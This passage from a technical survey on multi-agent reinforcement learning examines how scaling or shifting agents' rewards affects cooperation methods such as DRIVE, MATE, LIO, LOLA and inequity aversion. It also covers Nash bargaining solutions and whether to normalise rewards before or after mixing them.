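The researchers compared DRIVE with LIO, inequity aversion, ordinary policy gradient, and MATE with a token of 1. They used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest, where 12 agents collect apples that regrow more slowly if too few remain. They trained each method 20 times in each setting, and each run lasted 4,000 rounds of 10 episodes.

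With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE produced the most cooperation in both versions of the Coin Game and in Harvest. DRIVE was slightly ahead in the four-agent Coin Game, and MATE in Harvest.

The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways:

| Change | Scale over training | Effect on DRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Steady increase | From 1 to 5 | No significant effect |
| Exponential decay | From 1 to about 0.02 | No significant effect |
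| Steps | From 10 to about 14 | No significant effect |
| Shrinking waves | Between 0 and a falling maximum | Brief dips near 0, then recovery |

MATE maintained its level of cooperation only in Harvest with the steady increase. In every other case it cooperated significantly less, and sometimes less than agents without incentives. The threshold explains some of these failures. In the two-agent Coin Game, average payoffs per step imply a minimum token of 0.5, which rises to at least 5 with the stepped increase. The threshold doesn't explain why MATE also failed when rewards shrank, but this failure matches the earlier result with rewards multiplied by 0.1. LIO coped with all four changes in the four-agent Coin Game but deteriorated elsewhere.

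Inequity aversion failed in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma even with the original payoffs. Altmann, Phan and colleagues used a guilt weight of 0.05 and an envy weight of 5, the values that had worked best for Hughes and colleagues in games where agents could fine one another. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt alone makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium only if its weight is at least 1/3, and multiplying both agents' payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change that threshold. The failure therefore reflects a guilt weight that was too low for this game more than a sensitivity to scale.

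These experiments mainly support DRIVE's robustness to scaling all agents' rewards by the same factor. The only offset tested was 0.001, and no test changed agents' rewards in different ways.

### Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total

When a game has several equilibria, developers may want agents to choose the one with the highest total reward, but other ways of combining rewards can favor different outcomes. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) show this with a version of Battle of the Sexes in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. If both agents choose A, they get 4 and 1. If both choose B, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get 0. The total is highest at A, and the lower of the two rewards is highest at B. The product of the agents' average rewards is highest if they toss a shared fair coin to choose between A and B, which gives 3 × 1.5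 = 4.5, compared with 4 at either pure equilibrium.

| Agent 2's scale | Total at A | Total at B | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | Coin toss |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | Coin toss |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | Coin toss |

Rescaling agent 2's reward multiplies every product by the same number, so the coin toss still has the highest product. But rescaling can change which equilibrium has the highest total. Stastny and colleagues warn that agents trained separately for different ideas of fairness may fail to coordinate. The same could happen if two developers both maximised the total but measured agent 2's reward in different units. One agent would choose A and the other B, and both would get 0.

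The product rule comes from the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are what the agents get if they fail to agree. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) lists the four conditions that single out this solution, one of which is that rescaling or shifting any agent's utility must not change the agreement. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) traces this condition to the view that it is meaningless to say one person received more utility than another.

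The offset cancels only if d₂ shifts by the same amount as agent 2's reward. In the example, both agents get 0 if they disagree. If a program adds 5 to agent 2's reward but leaves d₂ at 0, the product is highest when the agents always choose A. Garrido-Merchán notes that designers have to specify these fallback returns but usually leave them implicit.

Ignoring units also has a drawback. Garrido-Merchán describes two agents who divide a pie. Agent 1's utility is its share x and agent 2's is √(1 − x), so agent 2 is more averse to risk. The Nash solution gives agent 1 two-thirds of the pie. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain, so agent 1 gets about 61.8% of the pie. Both solutions ignore per-agent scales, so choosing between them requires a view of fairness.

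Changes to utilities that aren't affine can move either solution. For example, squaring agent 2's utility keeps its preferences over shares in the same order but moves the Nash solution to an equal split. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) warns that fitting rewards to human comparisons can introduce such distortions by accident.

### Learning rules that multiply the agents' gradients

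Some agents take into account how their behaviour will change what others learn. In LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is about to take one ordinary gradient step. If V₁ and V₂ are the expected returns, agent 1 changes its policy by

δ·∇₁V₁ + δη·(∇₂V₁)ᵀ(∇₁∇₂V₂).

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each agent's policy, δ is agent 1's learning rate, and η is the size of the step agent 1 expects agent 2 to take. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second accounts for how agent 1 can influence agent 2's next step to benefit agent 1. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, while ordinary learners mostly defected.

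Multiplying agent 1's reward by k multiplies both terms in its update by k, which has the same effect as raising δ. Multiplying agent 2's reward by k multiplies only the second term, so agent 1 tries harder to influence agent 2 even though its own reward hasn't changed. Multiplying both rewards by k multiplies the first term by k and the second by k².

Battle of the Sexes shows how this can change the outcome. Suppose the players directly adjust p and q, their probabilities of choosing A. If k is the scale of player 2's reward and we correct player 2's learning rate for it, the speeds are proportional to

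Player 1: (3q − 1) + 3kη(3p − 1)

Player 2: (3p − 2) + 3η(3q − 2).

Starting from p = q = 0.5 with k = 1 and η = 0.1, the players move in opposite directions at equal speeds and approach p = 0.81 and q = 0.19. They don't approach the mixed equilibrium because the correction terms aren't 0 at that equilibrium. With k = 2, player 1 moves faster and both players end at (A, A), the outcome player 1 prefers. Doubling player 2's reward therefore helps player 1, even though we corrected player 2's learning rate. To restore the original path, we would also have to halve player 1's η.

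A constant offset cancels in the exact gradients, but an offset that depends on the opponent's action doesn't. If player 1 gets a bonus whenever player 2 chooses A, the bonus enters ∇₂V₁ and gives player 1 a reason to steer player 2 towards A.

LOLA can also disturb equilibria even when rewards are not rescaled. *COLA* (2022) reports that LOLA's correction can push agents away from points where ordinary gradient learning would be stable.

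Piche and colleagues train language models with a related method, Advantage Alignment. It adds a term, weighted by β, that multiplies agent 2's current advantage by a discounted sum of agent 1's past advantages. They estimate advantages by subtracting the average return of other games with the same random seed, but they don't divide by a standard deviation, so the best β depends on the scale of the rewards. In one of their games, two agents divide items that they value differently, but the items' total value in each round is the same for both agents, so their rewards are already comparable.

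### Normalising before or after mixing

If the agents' units are arbitrary, a program should normalise each agent's reward before mixing or comparing the rewards. Normalising afterwards can remove a scale shared by the whole mixture, but it can't recover the original balance between the agents.

| Order | Effect on fixed per-agent scales | Assumption about the agents' interests |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise each agent, then mix | Cancels them | One standard deviation of reward is worth the same to each agent |
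| Mix, then normalise | Leaves them in the mixture | One unit of original reward is worth the same to each agent |

In the first example of this section, both agents' rewards have a standard deviation of 1.92 when the agents choose at random. Halving agent 2's reward lowers its standard deviation to 0.96, so normalising the rewards first restores the requirement that w be at least 2/3. Normalising also removes the extra 5 in the inequity aversion example.

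Statistics that change during training can bring the problem back. Suppose agent 2 always cooperates while agent 1 still sometimes defects. Agent 1's rewards are then 3 or 5 and agent 2's are 3 or 0, so their standard deviations are in the ratio 2 to 3. In normalised units, agent 1 gains as much by defecting as agent 2 loses, so agent 1 needs a w of at least 1 to have no incentive to defect. With w = 0.8, mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium in the original units but not in the normalised units. A program can avoid this by measuring each agent's mean and standard deviation once, for example under random play, and keeping them fixed.

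Normalising again after mixing can still help keep the size of the updates stable. *GDPO* (2026), which trains a single agent on several kinds of reward, normalises each kind separately within a group of attempts, adds the results and then normalises the sum over the whole batch. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, explains that normalising only the sum lets the reward with the largest scale dominate.

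The same order would work for MATE and LIO. If a program normalises the game's rewards with fixed statistics before adding tokens or payments, multiplying the game's rewards by a constant no longer changes the relative size of the tokens or payments. In LOLA, the program would have to normalise both agents' returns before calculating the correction term.

If agents' rewards share a meaningful unit, such as money, normalising each agent's rewards separately discards their relative size. An agent with 1 dollar at stake would count as much as one with 1,000 dollars. Developers who want to maximise total earnings should therefore mix the rewards before normalising them.
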